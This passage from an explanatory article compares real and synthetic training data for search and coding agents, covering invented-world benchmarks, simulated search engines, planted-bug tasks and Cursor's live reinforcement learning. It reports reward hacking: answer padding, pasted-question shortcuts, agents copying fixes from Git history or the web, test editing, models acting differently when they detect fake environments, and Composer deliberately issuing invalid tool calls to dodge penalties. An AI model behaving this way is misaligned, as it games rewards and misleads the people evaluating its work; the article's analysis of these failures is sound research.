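| FRAMES | 21.3 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 34.9 |

Averaged over the three newer benchmarks, training in invented worlds produced higher scores than training on real questions for both Qwen models, but much of that lead comes from the benchmark with invented names. On its counterpart with real names, training on real questions scored slightly higher, by a margin within the statistical uncertainty. FRAMES is the best evidence for invented worlds, because its questions are about the real world and training in invented worlds still scored 6.3 and 4.2 points higher. The longer chains in that training may explain this better than the fictional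 facts do, since FRAMES also requires long chains.

Llama and Phi also did better on the newer benchmarks when trained on real questions than in invented worlds, although the gap was smaller than on the older benchmarks. This was true even though a couple of their runs on real questions became unstable, often about halfway through, and the team had to use an earlier saved version. *PhantomEnvironments* says its worlds are often better than real data on newer benchmarks, which is true for two of its four models.

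### How much the agents rely on memory

The paired benchmark measures memorisation directly. Gu and colleagues took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed everything in it consistently. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then produced two matching collections of over 6,000 documents each, with the same sentences and different names. Each question exists in both versions and needs the same reasoning, so they define

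knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

For the smaller Qwen model, this gap was 8 points before training. It grew to 11 after training on real questions and fell to zero after training in invented worlds. The instructions told the agents to answer only from search results, so a larger gap also means they followed that instruction less closely.

The results are less consistent across the other models. Averaged over the two runs in invented worlds, the gap went from 8.0 to −1.5 points for the larger Qwen model, from 4.8 to 3.8 for Llama and from 7.0 to 8.4 for Phi. The changes for Llama and Phi are well within the uncertainty. Gaps in points are also hard to compare between weak and strong agents. Before training, Llama scored 8.6 with real names and 3.8 without them, so real names more than doubled its score. After training, it scored 30.8 and 27.0, so a similar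 gap was a much smaller share of its score.

The Qwen models apparently closed the gap by learning to depend less on their knowledge when they searched, rather than by forgetting facts. When the researchers tested what the models could recall without searching, the scores of both Qwen models and Llama barely changed. Phi lost about 2 percentage points.

Memory doesn't help an agent search a company's private files or reports of last week's events, so the scores with invented names are the better guide for those uses. For questions about well-known public facts, memory can supply a missing step or suggest a good query, so a developer would have little reason to train the agent not to use it.

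### Filter questions and the verbatim query

The team also trained the smaller Qwen model and Llama on each of two variants with richer questions. In one, half the questions compared two people, such as who was older, the friend of Alice's parent or Bob's sister. In the other, questions could contain filters, such as "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice". Half had two or three filters, and the rest had one or none.

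Training on comparison questions improved results on comparison questions in the real-world tests, especially for Llama, which had been weak at them, but it did not improve the overall average. Training on filter questions transferred worse than training on plain chains, although filter questions look harder and more like something a person would ask.

The search tool caused this. It turns each query and each article into a list of numbers and returns the articles whose numbers are closest to the query's. If a question mentions a rare job or an exact date of birth, searching for the whole question often brings up the right article at once. The agent then gets the reward without working through the chain, and training reinforces this shortcut.

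One test question asked what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained on filter questions searched for the whole question, then for five near-copies of it, and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", a song by Julian Lennon, who performed "Valotte". The agent trained on plain chains first looked up the performer, then searched for the song McCartney had written for Lennon, and found "Hey Jude".

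The grader was correct, since the pasted query did find the right answers. The flaw was in the tasks, which lacked the difficulty that the designers wanted the agent to practise. Even an exact reward does not reveal this flaw, and the training score may look excellent. The researchers discovered the shortcut only by testing the agents on real questions and reading their searches.

### Unfamiliar worlds and a crowded index

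An agent could also have done well by memorising the 1,000 fictional people in its training world. To check, the researchers tested the agents in a new world of the same size, where they scored about as well, and in one ten times larger, where they did slightly worse. The Qwen models had also learned to search roughly in proportion to the number of hops in a question. Llama did this up to a point. Phi did not, and it gained least from the training.

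In another test, the researchers made the search results messier by putting the documents of all six benchmarks into one index. Long articles then competed with passages taken from the same pages, and facts about Geoffrey Hinton competed with identical facts about Caleb Ardent. The average score fell from 48.4 to 46.5 for the larger Qwen agent, from 42.1 to 40.7 for the smaller one, and from 35.1 to 29.9 for the Llama agent. The untrained Llama also lost about 15 percent of its score, so training had not made it more sensitive to the messier results. The published scores for the combined index do not include agents trained on real questions, so they do not show whether real data would have prepared the agents better.

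A larger collection of clean documents still differs greatly from the open web, which has advertising, broken pages and contradictory claims. The experiment did not cover the open web, and its largest model had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained on each kind of data separately and propose mixing the two as a next step.

### A language model as the search engine

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept the real questions but replaced the search engine with a second language model, which reads the agent's query and invents five short documents in the style of Google results. The researchers first fine-tuned this simulator on real search results that another model had sorted into useful and useless. One word in the simulator's instructions then determines whether it produces useful or useless documents. Developers can also have language models imitate websites and other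 tools.

This lets the training program make searching harder over time. The probability of useless documents at step *i* of *m* is

*p*ᵢ = *p*ₛ + (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ)(4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) ÷ 3

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ are the starting and final probabilities. For one model these were 0 and 0.75, so a quarter of the searches returned useless documents halfway through training and three-quarters did at the end. Most of the increase comes late, after the agent has learned how to use the tool.

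Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several simulators and with Google, and tested every version on Google. The average score was 32.8 percent after training with Google, 30.5 with a 3-billion-parameter simulator, 33.5 with a 7-billion one and 34.5 with a 14-billion one. The table gives one score per setting, so differences of about a point could be chance. When the largest simulator returned useless documents half the time throughout training, the score was 32.6, about the same as with Google. Any advantage therefore seems to have come from control over the difficulty, which a live search engine does not offer.

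The cost difference is clearer. About 64,000 searches cost $586.70 through a commercial service that supplies Google results and $70.80 with the largest simulator.

The simulator's instructions include the question and its correct answer, because it might otherwise lack the facts to write a useful document. As a result, a vague query may return the answer when a real search engine would have returned nothing helpful. The documents can also surround a correct answer with false statements. One sample about the 2018 Tour de France correctly placed Tom Dumoulin second but placed Geraint Thomas, who won, third. The error didn't affect the reward, which depended only on the known answer, but a simulator like this can't safely produce questions whose answers nobody has checked.

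The researchers also had to change the reward from exact matching to an F1 score based on words. With exact matching, the agent began to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one, which can work only if the check accepts an answer embedded in other text. Under F1, a ten-word answer containing both words of "Tom Dumoulin" scores 2 × 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.33, so padding is no longer worthwhile.

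### From prior knowledge to the live web

These experiments used short questions and small models. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, does long investigations on the web. Its developers trained it in three kinds of environment, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) argues that none of them combines stability, realism and low cost.

The developers call the first a prior world. The model receives a task and descriptions of its tools, then writes plans and actions from its existing knowledge, but no tool responds. This method costs nothing per action and never breaks down, so it can supply huge numbers of examples for the model to imitate early in training. The examples don't show whether the actions would have worked.

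The next environment is a simulated web, built from an offline 2024 copy of Wikipedia with its own search tools. It is fast and lets the developers repeat experiments exactly, but it contains only what Wikipedia contains, and they acknowledge a notable sim-to-real gap. They used it to generate examples and as a "wind tunnel" for testing reinforcement learning methods. The rise in reward in the simulation closely matched the rise on the live web. This is good evidence that developers can use the simulation to tell whether a training method works, but weaker evidence that an agent trained only in the simulation would do well outside it.

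The final reinforcement learning took place on the live web, which has the most realistic content, but each search costs money and the content changes from day to day. The developers made searches more predictable by storing results, repeating failed requests and switching to a backup when a search service went down. Without these measures, an agent could get a low score because a website was slow, and nobody could tell whether the cause was the website or a bad decision. Other teams avoid live sites during training for similar reasons. *MintAct* (2026), for instance, uses recorded and generated websites to avoid delays, bot detection and irreproducible results.

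Even on the live web, the questions were synthetic. A program collected real facts by following links between people, places and events, then made each question harder by replacing names with vague descriptions. In one example, the model must identify a cavalry regiment from clues about a commemorative coin and an officer who governed a western territory, then find which regiment it was exchanged for in the 1930s. The answer is short, so the reward could still be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As the model improved, the developers replaced questions that it always or never solved, which is practical only with a large supply of questions.

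The finished agent scored 43.4 percent on BrowseComp, a collection of 1,266 very hard search questions written by people. It did better than the other open models in the comparison but worse than OpenAI's o3, which scored 49.7 percent. There is no version trained on the live web from the start to compare it with, so we can't tell from the score how much the earlier stages contributed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, trained a related agent directly on the human-written BrowseComp test questions and got substantially poorer results than with synthetic ones. They suggest that the human-written questions were noisier and too few to learn a pattern from. The questions may also have been too difficult, since the model solved only 24.4 percent of BrowseComp before reinforcement learning, and many questions therefore probably produced groups in which every rollout failed.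 *WebSailor-V2* reports no scores for this experiment, which cannot separate the effect of human authorship from those of quantity and difficulty.

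## Coding agents trained on real bug reports and on planted bugs

Most large software projects include automated tests, small programs that run the code and check the results. These tests can grade a coding agent's work, much as answer keys grade a search agent's answers. A well-written test accepts any good fix. Tests work the same way for real and planted bugs, so both kinds of data can share a grader.

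### How a merged fix becomes a task

The standard recipe comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that draws on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue, in which somebody reports a bug or requests a change, and a pull request, in which a programmer proposes code to deal with it. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, have already merged (accepted) the pull request.

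The task's builder restores the code to its state just before the merge and installs the software the code depends on in a container, an isolated environment that a training program can copy and reset. The builder then runs the tests, including any that came with the pull request, on the old code and again on the code with the human fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail the first time and pass the second, so they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that a fix has not broken anything else.

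OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives only the issue and the old code, and succeeds only if its revised code passes every test in both sets. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the reported bug is that the software accepts usernames ending in a line break. A fail-to-pass test could submit such a username and expect an error, and pass-to-pass tests could check that ordinary usernames still work.

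SWE-bench's builders filtered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects down to 2,294 tasks, according to Jiang, Lo and Liu's *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Unless another benchmark is named, the scores below are the percentage of those 500 tasks that a model solved.

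Many pull requests have no suitable tests or no clear issue. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, used agents to fill these gaps and made 100,000 tasks out of 6 million pull requests. One agent sets up the container, another writes tests, and a third writes the task description. The third agent sees the tests, because the description must name any function that the tests call but the old code lacks. It also leaves out hints about the solution, which programmers often include when they describe a fix they have already written. In these tasks the bug and the fix are real, but the instructions and much of the grader are synthetic. The score of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rose from 22 to 64 percent after it was trained to imitate another model's successful rollouts on these tasks.

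### How a planted bug becomes a task

Planting a bug means breaking code that works, and the SWE-smith system does this in several ways. In one, a language model rewrites a function after seeing only its header and written description, and the new version often differs from the original in some way that matters. In another, a program converts the code into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its structure in which each condition, loop and operation is a separate node. It then makes a random change to the tree, such as deleting a condition or swapping one operator for another. For example, it could change "less than" to "at most" in a line that checks a bank balance.

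The existing tests then run on the original and the broken code. Those that pass on the original but fail on the broken code become the fail-to-pass tests, and if there are none, the bug does not become a task. The reference fix restores the original code. A language model uses this fix, the failing tests and their error messages to write an issue in the style of a user's report.

Planting bugs requires no pull request, and all the bugs planted in one version of a project can share a container. A real task usually needs its own container because the project's dependencies change over time. Planted bugs also have an advantage in grading, because the tests check how the code behaved before the bug was planted and so are unlikely to require a new function that the issue never mentions. However, the method can only produce bugs that the existing tests detect. Removing a whole feature, as Reflection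 does, makes larger tasks from the same material.

### Comparing and mixing the two

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, built both kinds of task from a pool of more than 3,000 Python projects:

| Measure | Real bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18,409 | 13,710 |
| Files changed by the fix, on average | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Lines changed by the fix, on average | 138.0 | 18.8 |
| Fail-to-pass tests, on average | 12.4 | 10.9 |
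| Pass-to-pass tests, on average | 74.6 | 41.2 |
| Valid training rollouts | 5,010 | 9,100 |

Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49 percent of the planted bugs as logic errors, compared with 30 percent of the real ones. Real bugs were about twice as likely to involve a mismatch between parts of a program, such as a function that receives the wrong inputs, and nearly three times as likely to involve badly handled or unusual input. Random edits to conditions and operators naturally produce logic errors, while mismatches often arise when somebody changes one part of a program without updating another.

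The valid rollouts came from a teacher model, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Tao and colleagues kept its attempts if they passed all the tests, and removed low-quality ones, such as those that cheated by editing the tests. This left an average of 0.66 valid rollouts per planted bug and 0.27 per real one. They then trained smaller Qwen models to imitate these rollouts.

This is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the tests were used to select examples but never as a reward. Easy tasks are useful for imitation because a teacher that nearly always solves them produces many examples. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a bug that the agent always fixes provides no training signal because every attempt gets the same reward, so the larger yield from planted bugs may not be an advantage there.

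Imitation can also make use of partly successful rollouts, which a pass-or-fail reward would score as zero. The researchers added 4,000 rollouts to the training data in which the teacher found the right file but failed to fix the bug, and the 8-billion-parameter student's score rose from 41.0 to 42.2 percent.

To test the effect of mixing, Tao and colleagues kept the same projects and added up to five planted bugs for each. Both the number of valid rollouts and the student's score rose. With the full mixture, Qwen3-32B went from 23.2 to 48.8 percent, and changes to the training method raised this to 52.6. Tao and colleagues conclude that the real tasks provide most of the benefit and the planted ones add to it. But adding planted bugs also made the training set larger, so the gain could come from quantity as much as from variety. The result supports using planted bugs when real ones run out,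 though it doesn't show that a planted bug is as useful as a real one.

### Bugs that arise by accident

SWE-smith's bugs are deliberate, but many real bugs are side effects of other work. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) imitates these by giving an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 a working project and asking it to invent and add a new feature without breaking anything. Whenever the new code made an existing test fail, the researchers kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they also told the agent to plant subtle bugs on purpose.

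The accidental bugs were harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 percent of them, compared with 55 percent of the bugs the agent planted on purpose, 66 percent of SWE-smith's, and 64 percent of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection built by reversing human programmers' changes. The accidental bugs were also spread more evenly across bug types, in proportions closer to those of real bugs.

The accidental bugs were less realistic in size, however. The change that caused an accidental bug affected 4.2 files on average and added about 416 more lines than it removed. The corresponding figures for SWE-bench Verified are 1.2 files and about 6 lines, which are much closer to those for SWE-smith. But SWE-bench Verified is an unusual sample of real work, because its fixes are much smaller than the real ones that Tao and colleagues collected, so it is a poor test of whether training on bugs caused by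 large changes helps agents with problems that need large fixes.

Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful Claude rollouts from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, then gave copies of it different further training:

| Further training | Score (%), average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| Imitation, bugs the agent planted on purpose | 49.9 |
| Imitation, more SWE-smith bugs | 50.5 |
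| Imitation, more R2E-Gym bugs | 50.7 |
| Imitation, accidental bugs | 51.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, accidental bugs | 52.4 |

Each round of imitation used about 1,200 extra rollouts. Accidental bugs did best, but they beat R2E-Gym's human changes by just 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. With a 14-billion-parameter model, imitating rollouts on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1 to 40.4, while reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2. The team used only accidental bugs for reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether they are better for it than the other kinds. Combining all the data gave the best results, 54.6 percent for the larger model and 45.3 percent for the smaller one.

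The benchmark includes 40 tasks whose fixes involve more than one file, where practice on sprawling bugs should help most. None of the 32-billion-parameter models solved more than one of these on average. Reinforcement learning also didn't improve results on the 95 tasks that are hardest for the strongest models. Sonwane and colleagues suggest that silent groups may be the reason.

The method also depends on the agent making mistakes. As coding models improve, they will break fewer tests when they add features, and so produce fewer accidental bugs. The researchers propose having the weaker model being trained create the bugs instead.

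### Learning to reverse real fixes

Merged fixes, read backwards, also show how working code could have become faulty. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real fixes from 688 projects and used them to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to turn correct files into buggy ones. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the model describes the change in words and another model carries it out. The instructions don't mention that the change is meant to cause a bug, so the second model has no reason to rely on its own idea of what a bug looks like.

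The researchers gave each method up to five attempts per file to produce a usable task, meaning a change that made at least one working test fail and that a person judged to be more than trivial. SWE-at-Scale succeeded for 72.6 percent of files and SWE-at-Scale+ for 94.0 percent, while SWE-smith's rewriting method reached 72.2 percent at best. BugPilot's method did much worse because adding a feature is not guaranteed to break something. BugPilot's method also used about 2.29 million tokens per task, compared with about 17,000 for the basic version of SWE-at-Scale.

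To measure realism, three software engineers compared each synthetic bug with a real one from the same code and chose the one they would be more likely to see at work. They chose the synthetic bug 55.9 percent of the time for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2 percent for SWE-at-Scale+. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, the figure would be about 50 percent. The higher figures probably mean that the synthetic bugs look more typical than real ones, but part of the case for using real data is that it includes unusual bugs.

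Four coding models solved between 17 and 37 percent of the SWE-at-Scale+ tasks, compared with 70 to 97 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower rates as a sign that the tasks are harder. Every task has a solution, because the original code passes the tests. But a language model wrote each issue from the code change and one failing test, so a capable agent could fail if the issue leaves out something the tests require.

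After 200 attempts per file, 88 percent of the method's usable bugs were still distinct, compared with 62 percent when a general-purpose model was prompted to modify the same files. Chen and colleagues trained only the model that makes the bugs and did not train a coding agent on them, so the evidence that more natural bugs produce better agents is still mostly BugPilot's lead of one or two points.

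### Answers in the version history

Projects on GitHub use Git, a program that records every change to the code. If a builder restores the old files but leaves the later history in the container, an agent can find the real fix with a single command. A copied fix passes the tests and earns the same reward as one the agent worked out itself.

Tao and colleagues found that their teacher model sometimes looked up the correct code in the repository's history. They deleted everything recorded after the date of the issue for real bugs, and the whole history for planted bugs, because the correct code came before the bug. The teacher had not relied on the history much, and its success rate on a sample of 100 tasks fell only from 31 to 30 percent. But the 32-billion-parameter student, trained on the cleaned data, scored 57.6 percent when the benchmark's containers included the later history and 52.6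 percent when they did not.

Stronger models exploit leaks more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and a coding model called Composer. Cursor used a language model to review 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful rollouts as ones in which Opus had looked up the fix. In most of these, Opus had found the fix on the public web. It had searched the Git history in 9 percent of all rollouts.

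Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for software package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent and Composer 2.5's from 74.7 to 54.0, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But the package downloads may still include a later version of the software with the bug fixed.

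These were tests of finished models, but a training environment with the same leak would reward copying whenever it worked, and copying is often easier than debugging. Learning to cheat tests can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future repository history from its containers. Keeping agents from finding answers on the web is harder, and this is a problem for planted bugs too, because the project has already published the correct code.

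### Tests that reject good fixes

The tests in a pull request are written for one programmer's solution and may fail other correct ones. OpenAI studied 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. For example, one task asks for pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to use type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue does not mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

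In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for work that the task didn't describe. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

These are fixed errors in the answer key. In the earlier formula for faulty graders, the rate of false rejection, *b*, is 1 for an agent that solves the problem but can't guess the name. Usually every rollout then fails and the agent learns nothing from the task. But if one rollout happens to choose the right name, GRPO strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

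An agent can also pass by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, and OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the small model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 97 percent, so it solved at least 67 of the flawed tasks, more likely from memory than through skill.

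OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In 9.4 percent of all tasks, human reviewers named tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main problem, more than twice the share that an automated review found.

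### What maintainers would reject

Even a good test usually checks only what the code does, but how the code is written also matters to the people who maintain it. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge.

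Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do what the issue required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution acceptable, about a third of the time the original programmers took for the whole job. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

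METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments.

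The models made 475 attempts and passed the tests in 265, or 56 percent. The maintainers would have merged about 21 percent of the attempts, or about 31 percent after dividing by 0.68. METR calculates an average gap of 24 points between the pass rate and the adjusted merge rate, and roughly half of the solutions that passed would not be merged even after the adjustment. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the bug. They had been asked to overlook missing tests, so their usual standard would have been stricter.

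The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do now.

The maintainers also looked at a few solutions that had failed the tests, and found good ones for only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as 19 percent.

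These figures give a rough estimate of how well the tests would work as a reward for mergeable code. Suppose that 31 percent of solutions deserve merging and that the tests accept all of them. The tests also accept another 25 percent of solutions, which come from the 69 percent that don't deserve merging, so the false acceptance rate, *a*, is about 25/69, or 0.36. With *b* near zero, the slope 1 − *a* − *b* is about 0.64. If the errors were random, they would only slow learning.

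The errors are systematic because the tests fail to measure the same qualities every time. An agent that pastes in a second copy of an existing function gets the same reward as one that reuses the first. If pasting passes slightly more often, training will favour it. Models with nearly equal test scores can also differ in qualities the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of METR's 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers objected to GPT-5's code quality much more often.

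Planted bugs have the same problem, because their tests check behaviour just as narrowly. One remedy is to have a second grader, like Xiaomi's, judge the solutions that pass, although that grader has its own biases. Maintainers' verdicts would be a more direct reward, but they would be slow to collect. They would also be noisy, since these four maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

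## A coding assistant trained on its users' reactions

People who use a coding assistant grade its work without meaning to when they keep an edit, undo it or write back to complain. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards for training its Composer models, which it also trains in simulated coding environments. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that its coding product is now Grok Build.

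Cursor began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

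The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28 percent larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

Composer is much larger than Tab and works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. Its reward is harder to design because one request can lead to hundreds of actions.

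### Simulating the computer but not the user

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes environments that closely copy real Cursor sessions. Each environment is a virtual machine that can run a full set of programming tools, including a browser. The model uses the same harness as the finished product, and a separate copy of Cursor's servers runs tools such as code search.

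Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that coding suits this approach better than robotics because developers can reproduce a computer accurately. A command usually does the same thing in a copy of a project as on the programmer's own machine. The copy isn't perfect, though. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then behaves differently.

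Users are harder to reproduce. They decide how much to explain, when to interrupt and whether the result is good enough, and two users may react differently to the same edit. Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, gives an idea of what users ask for, using tasks from the company's own engineers. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks, but the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10.

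In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a tool that translates the code into an older version of the language. A language model could simulate this engineer, but the agent would then be trained on the model's mistakes about how engineers behave.

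Simulated training has no user, so its reward has to cover everything the developers care about. For Composer 2, the reward covered correct code, brevity and good programming practice, with smaller rewards for style and communication and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. The developers also watched for unexpected behaviour and added rewards to correct it when necessary. At one point the model began leaving long reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

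Another penalty discourages wasted effort. If *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, the penalty is

((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 cost 2 more. Extra steps are therefore expensive on a quick request but cheap on a long one.

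Standard GRPO can give small rewards like these too much weight. Suppose all 16 rollouts are correct, but half score 1.00 and half score 0.98 because of a difference in style. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, 0.01, gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the rollouts had passed and half had failed. Cursor therefore leaves out this division.

### The five-hour loop

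Live training starts with a version of Composer that users already have. Software in the editor records what they do after each response, and Cursor's servers convert those records into rewards. Each cycle then updates the model using billions of tokens from these interactions.

An update based on users' reactions can make the model worse in some way that the reward doesn't measure. Cursor therefore runs the new version through its benchmarks, including CursorBench, and releases it only if its scores don't drop significantly. The cycle takes about five hours. Users receive the new version through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them, and their reactions supply the data for the next cycle.

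Cursor has not published its full reward, and Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal in the interview. He said only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025) summarises an earlier discussion in which the team considered signs such as whether users accept an edit, whether the code stays in the project, whether they switch to another model and whether they stop using Cursor.

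These signs are implicit feedback, because nobody asks the user for a rating. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give explicit feedback, but only from the people who click them. Implicit feedback comes from far more people but is harder to interpret. For example, a user may switch models because of the price, or delete good code because the plan has changed.

### Why the data must be fresh and the batches large

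Reinforcement learning of this kind estimates which change in the weights would raise the average reward. The standard formula is

∇*J* = E[*R* · ∇log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *J* is the average reward, *R* is the reward for one action, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights, and E for an average over situations and actions. The actions have to come from the model being updated, because sessions with an older version give an average over that version's actions.

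Suppose that users dislike long comments, and that half of Composer's edits contain them. One update might reduce that share to a tenth. A second update based on the same sessions would discourage long comments as strongly as if half the edits still had them, and might remove the useful ones too. Jackson and colleagues give this overshooting as a reason to collect new data for each update. Mathematical corrections for old data exist, but they add noise as the updated model grows more different from the one that produced the data.

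In simulation, Cursor produces new rollouts while the training program is still working through earlier ones, accepting slightly outdated data to keep its chips busy. In the live loop, it waits for fresh data from the new version's sessions, and Cassano says that chips stand idle for long periods.

The live reward is also noisy, so training on it requires large batches. Suppose a change in style raises the share of edits that users keep from 70 to 71 percent. It would take about 17,000 edits in each style for that gap to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

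Simulation reduces some of this noise by repeating the task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, explains in the same interview that a simulated task can have 16 or 128 rollouts, while a live request has only one. A high reward on a live request may only mean that the request was easy or the user undemanding, since there are no other attempts to compare it with.

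Mistakes also matter more in live training, because a bad rollout spoils a user's work, while in simulation it only wastes a little computing time. And people won't use a poor model long enough to train it. Cursor therefore teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation first, then adds live training, which Dzhulgakov calls the "cherry on top".

### Results for Composer 1.5

Cursor tested the live method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of a product. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 percent, and latency (the time users waited) fell by 10.3 percent.

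These are probably relative changes. If users had kept 70 percent of edits before, for example, the new figure would be about 71.6 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error. If the test was large, as Cursor's traffic would allow, the changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

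They also include no version that received the same amount of extra training in simulation. The test can therefore support the claim that live training improved Composer, but not that it improved Composer more than extra simulated training would have.

The share of edits that users keep can also rise without any edit improving. Suppose users keep 90 percent of the edits for 80 easy requests and 30 percent for 20 hard ones, or 78 percent overall. If the model stops attempting half of the hard requests, users keep 75 of the remaining 90 edits, or 83 percent. The results would be easier to interpret if they included how many requests led to an edit, especially because Composer did learn to avoid editing at one stage.

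The gains between versions were much larger. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, up from 44.2 percent for Composer 1.5, after more pretraining on code and a large reinforcement learning run in simulated environments. The difference in scale fits Dzhulgakov's description of live training as a finishing touch, although a benchmark score and a change in users' behaviour are not directly comparable.

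### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor has described two cases of reward hacking that arose during live training. In the first, Composer sometimes issued invalid tool calls, which could not run. Cursor originally discarded these examples, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, thereby avoiding a negative reward.

Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success. A genuine attempt earns on average

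0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

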